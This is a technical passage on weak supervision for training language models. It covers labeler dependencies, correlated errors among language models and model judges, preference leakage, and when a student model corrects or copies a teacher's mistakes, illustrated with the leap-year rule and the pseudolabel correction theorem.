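The observed votes are typically more probable under the wrong reading of the data than under the correct one. In the wrong reading, the coin flip is the truth, so the five copies are always right and the five accurate labelers are each right half the time. Any pattern of votes that occurs then has probability $\frac{1}{2}\times\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \frac{1}{64}$. In the correct reading, the model must treat the copies as five separate coins that happen to match every time, which also contributes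 a factor of $\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^5$. The accurate labelers' occasional mistakes lower the probability a little further, typically to about 1/85. The wrong reading is therefore favored by a factor of about 1.3 on each example and more than $10^{120}$ over a thousand examples, so more data makes the model more certain of it.

The resulting labels are right half the time. A plain majority vote, which the method was meant to improve on, would be right about 74% of the time with ties broken at random.

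Labelers are rarely exact copies of each other, but Ratner and colleagues saw many Snorkel users write dependent ones, such as slight variations on one text pattern or rules drawing on overlapping databases. Chen and colleagues show that unmodeled dependencies bias the estimated accuracies, and that this bias does not shrink as unlabeled examples accumulate. Labeled examples avoid the bias because they allow each labeler to be compared directly with the truth. In a case study with real labelers, the labels reached an F1 of 64.8 when the accuracies were estimated from votes alone and 71.8 when they were estimated from the same amount of labeled data. Chen and colleagues also tried estimating each labeler's accuracy with every possible pair of partners and taking the median, which needs no labels and raised the F1 from 64.8 to 68.1. The median is reliable only if, in most pairs, the partners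 do not depend on the labeler or on each other.

### Learning dependencies from the votes

If users know which labelers depend on each other, the model can include those dependencies and avoid counting the same evidence twice. In the 2016 version of data programming, users specified the dependencies by hand, for example by marking two labeling functions as near-duplicates or one as correcting another's mistakes. Later methods try to infer them from the labelers' votes.

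A fourth labeler makes this possible in principle. Four labelers have six agreement rates but only four unknown accuracies, so the rates must satisfy some checks if the errors are independent. One is that

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda_1\lambda_2]\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda_3\lambda_4] = \mathbb{E}[\lambda_1\lambda_3]\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda_2\lambda_4],$$

since both sides equal $a_1a_2a_3a_4$. If all four are 80% accurate and labeler 2 copies labeler 1, the left side is 0.36 and the right side 0.13, so the votes prove that a link exists somewhere.

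The votes alone do not prove which labelers share errors. When yes and no are equally common, every pattern of votes is exactly as frequent if one of labelers 1 and 2 copies the other as it would be if both were perfect and labelers 3 and 4 were 68% accurate with linked errors. Adding a fifth labeler, independent and 80% accurate, lets a method identify the copied pair, but only if the method prefers explanations with few links between labelers. Copying still requires one link, while the other explanation now requires three, among labelers 3, 4 and 5.

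Bach, He and colleagues (2017), in *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data*, build this preference into their method. They take each labeler in turn and predict its vote from the votes of all the others, with the unknown truth averaged out. For labeler $j$ the software minimizes

$$-\log p_\theta(\lambda_j \mid \lambda_{\text{others}}) + \epsilon\,\lVert\theta\rVert_1,$$

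where $\theta$ holds the strengths of all possible links and $\epsilon$ sets a price on them. The price pushes weak links to zero, and the method keeps those that remain strong. It sorted through 100 labelers in 15 seconds, against more than 40 minutes for fitting every link at once, and it improved existing applications by 1.5 F1 points on average.

Their proof that the method finds the right links has three main conditions. The true pattern must be among those the method considers, each labeler's vote must add information about the links that the other votes lack, and every real link must have some minimum strength. The proof also requires enough labelers with better-than-chance accuracy to give a rough idea of the truth, which the method can then refine.

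Varma, Sala and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models*, look at all the labelers together. They compute the covariance matrix of the votes, which records how each pair varies together, and invert it. The inverse splits into two parts:

$$\Sigma_O^{-1} = K_O - zz^{\top}.$$

$K_O$ is sparse: most of its entries are zero, and its off-diagonal entries are nonzero only where two labelers are directly linked. The other part, $zz^{\top}$, is low-rank because a single list of numbers $z$, one per labeler, generates it. This part represents the effect of the unseen truth on every labeler. The method searches for the sparsest and lowest-rank pair of matrices that reproduces the observed matrix, then identifies the links from the nonzero off-diagonal entries of the sparse one.

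This split is unique only if the two parts look different enough. Varma and colleagues guarantee this difference by requiring a minimum number of labelers, which grows with the square of $d$, the most links any one labeler has. Even if all the accuracies and correlations are alike, the minimum is 41 labelers when $d$ is 1 and 369 when $d$ is 3. The guarantee is cautious, since the method also beat assuming independence by an average of 3.8 F1 points on four real tasks with between 3 and 33 labelers. For X-rays of bone tumors, it found two groups of three labelers each, and the links made sense because one group relied on the sharpness of the tumor's edge and the other on its shape.

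With only a few labelers, though, the data may not show which explanation is right. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) shows that models with different assumptions about how medical tests' errors are related can fit the results of a handful of tests about equally well, yet imply different accuracies for those tests. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of methods for diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, says this problem arises with ten or fewer tests.

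### An error that every labeler shares

Both ways of finding links assume that most labelers are unlinked. If one cause affects all of them, its effect on the votes is no longer sparse. It becomes low-rank, like the effect of the truth, and a method that allows for only one hidden factor will merge the two. *CARE* (2026) criticizes many existing methods for this problem when the labelers are language models. Something other than quality can influence all the scores, and a model with a single hidden variable then gives biased labels. A method can allow for more hidden factors, but nothing in the votes identifies which one is the truth.

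Suppose five labelers identify leap years by checking only whether the year is divisible by four, and each also slips at random on 10% of questions. On ordinary years, each labeler is right 90% of the time and the majority is right 99.1% of the time. On years like 1900, which the rule gets wrong, a labeler is right only when it slips, so each is right 10% of the time and the majority 0.9% of the time. Majority voting raises overall accuracy from 89.4% to 98.4%, but it also makes the systematic error almost perfectly consistent, because it removes the random slips that happened to produce correct answers about years like 1900.

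Even a careful analysis of the votes could not reveal the error, because two candidate truths predict exactly the same votes for every year and any number of labelers. One is the modern calendar, with its exception for century years, and the other is the older Julian calendar, which had no exception. If the Julian calendar is the truth, every labeler is 90% accurate and all the errors are independent. If the modern calendar is the truth, every labeler is 89.4% accurate and the errors coincide on century years. A method that favors fewer links between labelers will select the Julian calendar, because that explanation needs none.

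If the true answers were reversed on any set of inputs where all the labelers share an error, and nowhere else, the labelers' votes would stay the same. Any calculation based on those votes would therefore give the same result for both versions of the truth. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a general form of this for measuring a classifier's accuracy. If two labeling rules both fit the observations, some classifier is more accurate under one than under the other, and no method can estimate both accuracies correctly from the same observations.

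In practice, the failure makes labelers look better than they are. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, explains that under widely applicable conditions these models in effect define the hidden truth so as to make the estimated error rates as small as possible. Two cases with a trustworthy answer key show how large the gap can be:

- Three tests for hearing loss were given to 666 people. From the agreement among the tests, the model put the false-positive rate of one test at 12.9%. A definitive examination put it at 40.1%.
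- A survey asked 954 University of Maryland graduates in three different ways about bad grades. Based on their answers alone, the model estimated that 2.1% of those with a D or F denied it on one question. University records showed that 26.2% did.

People who hide a bad grade presumably hide it each time, so three questions to one person are not three independent labelers.

Deciding between the candidate truths requires evidence from outside the votes. This might be knowledge of how the labelers work, such as the fact that they all consulted one database, or a set of verified answers. *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, reports encouraging work by Albert and Dodd on verified answers. When a definitive test was available for even a small percentage of cases, the estimated error rates hardly changed with the model's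 assumptions about dependence.

That result concerns average error rates, and a random check can miss a narrow systematic error. The leap-year rule is wrong on three years in 400. If someone verifies 200 randomly chosen answers, there is a 22% chance that none involves such a year. With 400 answers, the chance is still 5%. Checking a few century years would reveal the error, but only someone who already suspected the rule would do that.

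Adding one labeler that applies the full rule does not correct the errors either. The other five outvote it on every affected year, and a fitted model lowers its estimated accuracy because it disagrees with them. Its repeated disagreement on century years is still useful, because it shows a person which answers to check.

### One teacher, sampled many times

Developers who ask one teacher model the same question several times and keep the most common answer are in effect polling a single labeler repeatedly. The samples differ only because the model picks its words partly at random, so a majority vote can remove mistakes caused by this randomness but not mistakes that recur in every sample, such as the empty test outputs in Wu and colleagues' programming data.

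How much repeated sampling helps depends on how the teacher's errors are spread over the questions. For example, two teachers might each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. One has an 80% chance of being right on every question, so its samples behave like independent labelers, and a majority vote over five of them is right 94.2% of the time. The other is always right on 80% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, so its accuracy stays at 80% after voting.

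A real teacher is probably somewhere in between. Suppose it is always right on 65% of questions, right 60% of the time on another 25%, and never right on the last 10%. A single sample is again right 80% of the time. Voting over five samples raises this only to 82%, and voting over very many approaches 90%. The vote converges on the teacher's most likely answer, so its accuracy is limited by the share of questions on which that answer is correct.

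Labels produced by rewording the prompt, or by asking two versions of the same model, resemble the near-duplicate rules that users wrote in Snorkel. Different teacher models give more independent votes, but how much more independent has to be measured. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that language models used as judges share pretraining data, model families and later training, so their errors need not follow the classical assumptions.

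If the models fall into groups that each share an origin, it may be wiser to treat each group as one labeler. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) studies methods for detecting such groups from votes, though the votes cannot determine all the parameters of its general model. By the three-labeler argument, one would then want at least three groups with independent errors, however many models each group contains. Many instruction datasets fall short of that. For example, a single teacher wrote most of the answers in the data for the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model.

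The comparison between teachers and labelers is loose in two important ways. One is that answers are free text. Two correct summaries of a letter rarely match word for word, so a vote needs something short to compare, such as a final number or the output of a program. A long answer also contains many claims, and may mix shared errors with random ones. Alpaca's answer about the 63 rescued bears probably has both. Ten samples of it might well give different numbers, which would show that the number was a guess. But if all ten described a rescue, they would share the error of writing a summary at all, and a vote would not catch it.

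An advantage of free text over yes-or-no labels is that independent labelers who get a number wrong will usually give different wrong numbers, so the correct answer can win with well under half the votes. Several labelers giving the same wrong number is therefore a strong sign that their errors share a cause, though it takes evidence other than the votes to show that the number is wrong.

A more basic difference is that most instructions in these datasets have one answer from one source, so there are no votes to compare and the methods for estimating accuracy can't be used. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that when a single noisy labeler's error rates are unknown, the best classifier is identifiable only if there are two equally common classes. This holds even if the labeler's errors do not depend on the input and one knows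 how common each true label is.

When each instruction has only one answer, that answer can be compared only with answers to similar instructions. Fitting the student model to all the answers makes this comparison implicitly. Unlike ordinary supervised fine-tuning, data programming gives doubtful labels less influence at this stage.

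## How often language models make the same mistakes

Whether a second teacher or a model judge can correct a teacher's errors depends on how often both models give the same wrong answer. Theory does not determine this rate, but multiple-choice tests can measure it, because many models answer the same questions and an answer key shows which answers are wrong.

### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' published answers from two leaderboards. The one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, covered 349 models on 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM covered 71 models on 14,042. For each pair of models, the paper counts how often their answers matched on the questions both got wrong.

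They left out correct answers because overall agreement mostly reflects accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. For two models that are each right half the time, the figure is 25%. Agreement on right answers is also harmless in training data, whereas a student model learns a wrong answer most reliably when several teacher models would give it.

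On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the average pair of models gave the same answer to 42% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with the 13% expected if each had picked a wrong option at random. On HELM, the figures were 60% and 33%. HELM questions have three wrong options and most of the Hugging Face ones have nine, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than expected by chance.

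Two models could choose the same wrong answer more often than chance without sharing any training data, because test writers often choose wrong options that look right. The cause matters less for instruction data, since two teacher models that make the same error will both include it in the data they generate.

Models with a common origin are more likely to make the same mistakes. On Hugging Face, when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs if they had the same developer, and 7.6 points more often if they had the same base architecture. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy had a larger effect. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average give the same wrong answer about 13.5 points more often on HELM than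 two average models, and 5 points more often on Hugging Face. Choosing the best available models as teachers therefore tends to mean choosing models with similar errors.

Models from different developers can also give the same wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

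Errors in the answer key explain some of the agreement. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with over 12,000 questions, and found seven questions on which at least 36 of them chose the same answer and were marked wrong. On six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was right. Such questions are rare, but accurate models make few real mistakes, so a faulty key probably accounts for a larger share of their apparent errors.

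The pattern also appears outside multiple choice. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well resumes fit job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with the researchers' own. For two models of average accuracy from different developers, the errors correlated at about 0.65, though what counts as an error is more subjective in this task.

### CAPA and what it predicts

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a measure that also takes account of how confident each model is. Their measure is called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It starts from the probability that two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities:

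$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o \mid x)\,p_2(o \mid x),$$

where $D$ is the set of questions and $o$ runs over the options. It then subtracts the agreement that one would expect from two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{n_x - 1}, \qquad \kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

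Here $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and $n_x$ is the number of options. A CAPA value $\kappa_p$ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

CAPA can be well above zero for two models that never give the same wrong answer, just because they tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose two fully confident models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. Both are right on 75% and both wrong on 15%, and they give the same wrong answer to 10% of all questions. They agree on 85% of the questions, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.653, and CAPA is 0.57. If their wrong answers never matched, they would still agree on 75% and CAPA would be 0.28. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, criticize CAPA for counting agreement on right answers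 too.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study nine model judges, which marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions without seeing the answer key. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this arises because better models are both more similar to good judges and more often right, but after controlling for accuracy, the correlation for each judge was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct and 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51%.

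In another experiment, three larger models learned 15 language tasks from labels produced by four small models that had already been trained on those tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small models' 79.2%. The gain was greater when the two models had been less similar beforehand, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity, as measured by CAPA, and the gain. Controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models weakened the correlation to −0.35, so that difference accounts for much of the relationship but not all of it. The experiments didn't vary similarity directly, so the cause remains uncertain.

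Among 130 models from Hugging Face's leaderboard, CAPA was higher for more accurate models, even when Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers. Harder questions raised CAPA only slightly, so they don't seem to be the main reason for this trend.

### Measurements from 2026

Most of the models in these two studies are now old. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, July 2026) compared GPT-4.1, which wrote and ranked some of Olmo 3's training data, with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level questions. The chance figures account for each model's tendency to favor certain answer positions.

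| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

With so few shared errors, these percentages are rough, and the result for Opus could be chance. The rows also overlap because all four models missed the same six questions. Ding notes that a few questions seem ambiguous or have the wrong answer key. But most of the shared errors were confident ones, which each model repeated in most of its samples.

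A developer who samples one teacher model many times and keeps only its consistent answers would still keep many errors. In 77% of the results for graduate-level questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of 50 samples, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

In a broader study, Tieman and Markou tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. Their measure counts only matching wrong answers, and its chance level accounts for wrong options that models in general tend to choose. The average pair of models still scored about 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The chance level assumes that the two models miss questions independently, so some of this excess may come from hard questions that most models miss.

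Panels of judges show the same problem on a larger scale. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes on three similar tasks, about the same as Kohli's nine. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a higher figure of 3.5 votes for ten judges.

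The figure is even higher for forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events correlated at 0.77 on average. This probably overstates how alike the models are, because an event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

### Mixing several teachers

Suppose two teacher models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. They are both wrong on 10 questions, and they give the same wrong answer to 6 of those 10, which is the average rate on HELM. If each teacher writes half of the training answers to every question, all the answers will be correct for 70 questions and half will be correct for 20. For 6 questions, all the answers will be wrong in the same way, and for the last 4, they will be split between two different wrong answers.

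Mixing the two teachers' data cuts the number of questions with only wrong answers from 20 to 6. The student can't learn the right answers to those 6 from this data. Mixing also adds the second teacher's errors on 10 questions that the first answered correctly. Where the teachers disagree, the student has to rely on its earlier knowledge or a third teacher.

Adding teachers can even make a student worse if some of them are weaker. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compares 15 models on legal questions. The best single model answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote got only 84.3%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A student that exactly matched an equal mixture of these models' answers and always gave its most likely answer would do about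 as well as the vote, so it would have learned more from the best model alone.

The obvious signs that two teachers will make different errors are unreliable. For 15 small models estimating quantities, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.59 between different models, with no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs. Faulty reference answers were not the main cause of the correlation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that differ only in the random seed of their training, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. Using different models therefore reduces shared errors, but considerable correlation remains.

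Tieman and Markou tested whether models that write differently also make different errors. Differences in meaning between two models' open-ended answers were almost unrelated to how often the models shared errors. Differences in how the text was put together, measured by how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together, predicted shared errors better. By this measure, the most different pairs had about half the excess agreement of the most similar ones (0.086 against 0.167). But the relationship was fairly weak for individual pairs, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing models this way improves a group's answers.

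Comparing the models' errors on questions with known answers is more direct. Li, Yu and Li built panels of five or seven judges by starting with the most accurate models and replacing at most two. This raised a measure of panel diversity by 25% to 56% and panel accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The models they removed ranked among the six most accurate and those they added ranked 15th or lower, so the gain came from dropping strong models that duplicated each other. The same approach might work for choosing teachers, but a panel votes on each item, whereas teachers usually answer different instructions.

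### Filtering with a model judge

Suppose the second of the two 80% models judges the first model's answers and keeps only those that match its own. It keeps the 70 answers that both models got right and the 6 on which they made the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers falls from 20% to about 8%. But the judge made all of the remaining errors too, so running it again will not remove any of them. It also discards 10 correct answers, on questions that it gets wrong itself.

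Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers instead of the answer key. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grading model, especially those from the same developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

A judge need not work this crudely, because it can also check an answer's reasoning. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 models on nine benchmarks. They measured a judge's benefit as

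$$\text{gain} = \text{share of accepted answers that are correct} - \text{share of all answers that are correct},$$

which comes to about 12 points in the example. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, slightly larger within a family, and largest across families. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the judge accepted. Stronger models were better at judging other families but more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their relatives. Part of the reason may be that recent reasoning models already check their work as they write: Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their answers, which leaves a second check by the same model less to find.

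Judges helped most with mathematics and logic, where checking an answer can be easier than finding it, and least with factual recall, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. This limits their use for instruction data, where they are most needed to catch false statements in ordinary chat.

A model judging answers can miss the kinds of errors it makes itself. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) had experts mark errors in 900 answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, then asked 12 models to find the faulty answers. The table gives the share of faulty answers that two of these judges caught. The GPT-4 judge is the same version that wrote the GPT-4 answers.

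| Task | GPT-4 judging GPT-4 | GPT-4 judging Llama 2 | Claude 3 Opus judging GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus judging Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing mathematical problems | 48% | 81% | 36% | 73% |
| Checking claims against evidence | 7% | 26% | 39% | 33% |
| Spotting unanswerable questions | 12% | 45% | 26% | 13% |

GPT-4 caught far fewer of its own errors than of Llama 2's on all three tasks. Claude also caught far fewer of GPT-4's errors than of Llama 2's on the first task, which suggests that GPT-4's mathematical errors were harder to find. On the other two tasks, Claude caught more of GPT-4's errors than of Llama 2's, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why GPT-4 missed so many of its own. A likely explanation is that GPT-4 made the same mistakes when checking answers as when writing them, though Claude also raised more false alarms about GPT-4's answers on these two tasks.

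Kamoi and colleagues also tried a majority vote of several models, which detected errors no better than single models. Judges have improved greatly since 2024, so the detection rates are out of date.

### Judges related to the teacher

Developers often use the same model, or a close relative, to write training answers and to judge the student trained on them. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun et al., 2025) measured the resulting bias. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against each other.

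The bias score measures how much higher a student's win rate is under its own teacher than its average under both teachers in the pair. If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other does, the average is 50% and the score is 20%, because 60 is 20% higher than 50. With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The bias is common but doesn't affect every pair of teachers.

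The bias weakened as the judge became more distantly related to the teacher. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the average bias score was 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series, and 2.8% when they were older models from the same companies. Mixing in answers from other sources reduced the bias roughly in proportion to their share, with no safe threshold.

Much of this bias concerns style rather than shared factual mistakes. In a later version of the test, another model rewrote the answers to remove their style while keeping their content, and the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics. Still, a filter with this bias would tend to keep answers written in the judge's style, whether or not they are correct. The same judge would then overrate a student that had learned this style, so a high score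 from the teacher is weak evidence that the student avoided the teacher's errors.

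## When the student corrects the teacher and when it copies the error

A student model can become more accurate than the answers it was trained on, an effect weak supervision researchers call pseudolabel correction. It can also copy the teacher's mistakes. The outcome depends less on the share of wrong answers than on whether the student can fit them without also making mistakes on similar examples that the teacher answered correctly.

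### Random errors below one half

Suppose each of a teacher's yes-or-no answers is flipped at random with probability $\rho$, whatever the question. If $\rho$ is below one half, a student that gives its most likely answer can still be right every time, as in the leap-year example, because the right answer is the more common one in the data. At one half, as the textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* points out, every label is a coin flip and no amount of computation helps.

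The closer the error rate $\rho$ is to one half, the more data the student needs. If the student effectively takes a majority vote over 25 similar examples, it is almost always right at $\rho = 0.2$ but right only 85% of the time at $\rho = 0.4$. With 101 examples, its accuracy at $\rho = 0.4$ rises to about 98%. If a question has nine wrong options and the errors are spread evenly over them, the right answer remains the most common until 90% of the answers are wrong.

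Random errors can also favor one answer. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) studies two-class labels that flip independently, with a different probability for each class. For example, a teacher might label 40% of positive reviews as negative and never make the opposite mistake. When a review is clearly positive or negative, the correct label is still the more common one. But if a short review is ambiguous and has an 80% chance of being positive, the teacher labels such reviews positive only 48% of the time, and the student's most likely answer becomes "negative". The paper shows how to change the training loss so that, averaged over the random flips, it equals the loss on correct labels. On artificial data, its methods reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted. Ordinary SFT doesn't make this correction, which would require an estimate of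 the flip rates.

All of this concerns the student's most likely answer, but chat assistants usually sample their answers, and a student that samples makes mistakes as often as its teacher did. Developers can reduce these mistakes by lowering the sampling temperature, which makes likely answers even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, an error rate of 20% falls to about 6%. Small error rates still add up in long answers. If each of 50 statements has a 2% chance of a random mistake, 64% of sampled answers contain at least one, even though the most likely version of every statement is right.

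### Errors fixed by the input

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, object that theories of random noise do not describe a teacher that is itself a model. A model's answer depends on its input, and no outside process flips it afterwards, so the probability of an error at any given input is either 0 or 1. The classical condition requires that probability to be below one half, so a teacher with an average error rate of 10% still fails it on exactly the inputs it gets wrong.

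A language model that samples its answers can still be close to a fixed function of its input, as GPT-4.1 was on most of the graduate-level questions in Ding's test.

Older results on weak supervision don't explain pseudolabel correction either. The guarantee for data programming assumes that the input carries no information about the true label beyond the votes. Lang and colleagues note that, under this assumption, training a student would gain nothing over using the votes directly. Another published bound, applied to their example, limits the student's error on the labeled inputs to $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the teacher's error rate. For a teacher that is wrong 10% of the time, the limit is 36%, so the bound doesn't show that the student improves on the teacher.

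In the example, the teacher is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise abstains. A student whose only input is which words occur can put all its weight on those two words, and it then reproduces every label the teacher gave, including the wrong ones. Isolating the two words is much harder for a student built on SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that places texts with similar meanings close together. The same labels can therefore produce a copy of the teacher or a student that improves on it, depending on how the student represents the text.

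### The pseudolabel correction theorem

Lang and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Take all the inputs that the teacher labels and that share one true answer, $i$, and call this set $S_i$. The good inputs are those the teacher labels correctly, the bad inputs are the rest, and $\alpha_i$ is the share of bad ones, which must be below one half. The theorem relies on three ideas:

- The **neighborhood** $\mathcal N(x)$ is the set of inputs that count as close to $x$, such as its fluent paraphrases. Closeness has to be mutual.
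- A student $f$ is **robust** at $x$ if it gives $x$ and all its neighbors the same answer. $R(f)$ is the set of inputs where this holds. A looser version allows disagreement with a small share of the neighbors.
- **Expansion** means that large sets of good inputs have neighbors among many of the bad ones. For a set $U$ of good inputs, $(c,q)$-expansion requires

$$P(\mathcal N(U) \mid \text{bad}) > c\,P(U \mid \text{good}) \quad \text{whenever } P(U \mid \text{good}) > q.$$

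With $c = 0.9$, a set $U$ that covers half the good inputs must neighbor more than 45% of the bad ones. The condition has to hold only for sets that some possible student answers both correctly and robustly.

Suppose this expansion holds with $q < \frac34(1-2\alpha_i)$. Take any possible student $f$ for which the share of $S_i$ where it disagrees with the teacher or is not robust is at most $\frac14(1-\alpha_i+3c\alpha_i)$. Then

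$$\mathrm{err}(f,y \mid S_i) \;\le\; \frac{2\alpha_i}{1-2\alpha_i}\,P(\overline{R(f)} \mid S_i) \;+\; \mathrm{err}(f,\tilde y \mid S_i) \;+\; \alpha_i\left(1-\tfrac32 c\right).$$

The left side is the student's true error rate. On the right, $P(\overline{R(f)} \mid S_i)$ is the share of inputs where the student is not robust, and $\mathrm{err}(f,\tilde y \mid S_i)$ is how often it disagrees with the teacher's labels $\tilde y$.

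The core of the proof is short:

1. Take the good inputs that the student answers correctly and robustly.
2. By expansion, these have neighbors among a large share of the bad inputs.
3. Because the student is robust, it gives those neighbors the same answer, which is right because everything in $S_i$ has the same true answer.
4. So if the student is correct and robust on 95% of the good inputs and $c$ is 0.9, it corrects at least 85.5% of the teacher's errors.

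The student can copy most of the teacher's errors only if it also gets many correctly labeled neighbors wrong or answers close paraphrases inconsistently. Training on the teacher's labels penalizes wrong answers on correctly labeled inputs, so when expansion is strong, copying the errors raises the total training loss.

Suppose the teacher is wrong on 20% of inputs, the student disagrees with it on 20%, and the student is not robust on 1%. Without expansion, the only guarantee is that the student's error is at most 40%, the sum of the first two figures. With $c = 0.9$, the theorem lowers this limit to 13.7%, and a tighter version in the appendix lowers it to 5.7%. With $c = 0.5$, the limits are 25.7% and 23.1%, both above the teacher's 20% error, so the theorem no longer guarantees any correction.

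Lang and colleagues tested the tighter version on IMDb film reviews, with the two-word rule as teacher and a simple classifier on SentenceBERT as student. To measure expansion, they used language models to paraphrase reviews.

| True label | Teacher's error | Measured $c$ | Student disagrees with teacher | Limit from the theorem | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 12% | 5% | 4% |
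| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net correction on positive ones, in line with the limits. This agreement is encouraging, but it comes from one dataset with two classes. The search for the worst-expanding set is also a heuristic, so the true values of $c$ may be lower. The limits also seem slightly generous, since both were calculated by assuming that the student is robust everywhere.

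### Where the wrong rule is simpler

The leap-year teacher, which ignores the exception for century years, is a harder case for the student. Out of every 400 years, 303 are not leap years, and the teacher gets three of them wrong, so $\alpha_i$ is about 1%. Whether the theorem helps depends on what counts as a neighbor.

If neighbors are rewordings of the same question, every neighbor of a question about 1900 is also about 1900, and the teacher gets it wrong too. No question the teacher answers correctly has a neighbor it answers incorrectly, so there is no expansion. A student that copies the teacher's rule is perfectly robust, agrees with every training answer, and has exactly the teacher's error rate.

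If neighbors are adjacent years, 1900 lies between two years the teacher gets right. But a student that knows the ordinary leap years has to change its answer between 1903 and 1904, so it isn't robust at the years just before and after a leap year, which are about two thirds of all common years. The theorem doesn't apply because it requires robustness on roughly three quarters of common years.

Either way, the rule "divisible by four" fits all the data and causes no mistakes elsewhere that training would penalize. The film reviews are different because a positive review can be paraphrased without the word "horrible", and most reviews with a similar meaning have the right label. Divisibility by four, by contrast, is most of what makes a year a leap year. Many misconceptions in instruction data are presumably like this, close to the truth and wrong only in exceptional cases.

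The student's earlier knowledge might still protect it from copying the error. Lang and colleagues also allow neighborhoods defined by closeness in a pretrained model's representation. A student that already knew the calendar might represent 1900 much like other common years, so fitting the teacher's answer would mean separating 1900 from those years. However, their experiment kept the pretrained representation fixed and trained only a classifier on top, while fine-tuning a language model can change the representation.

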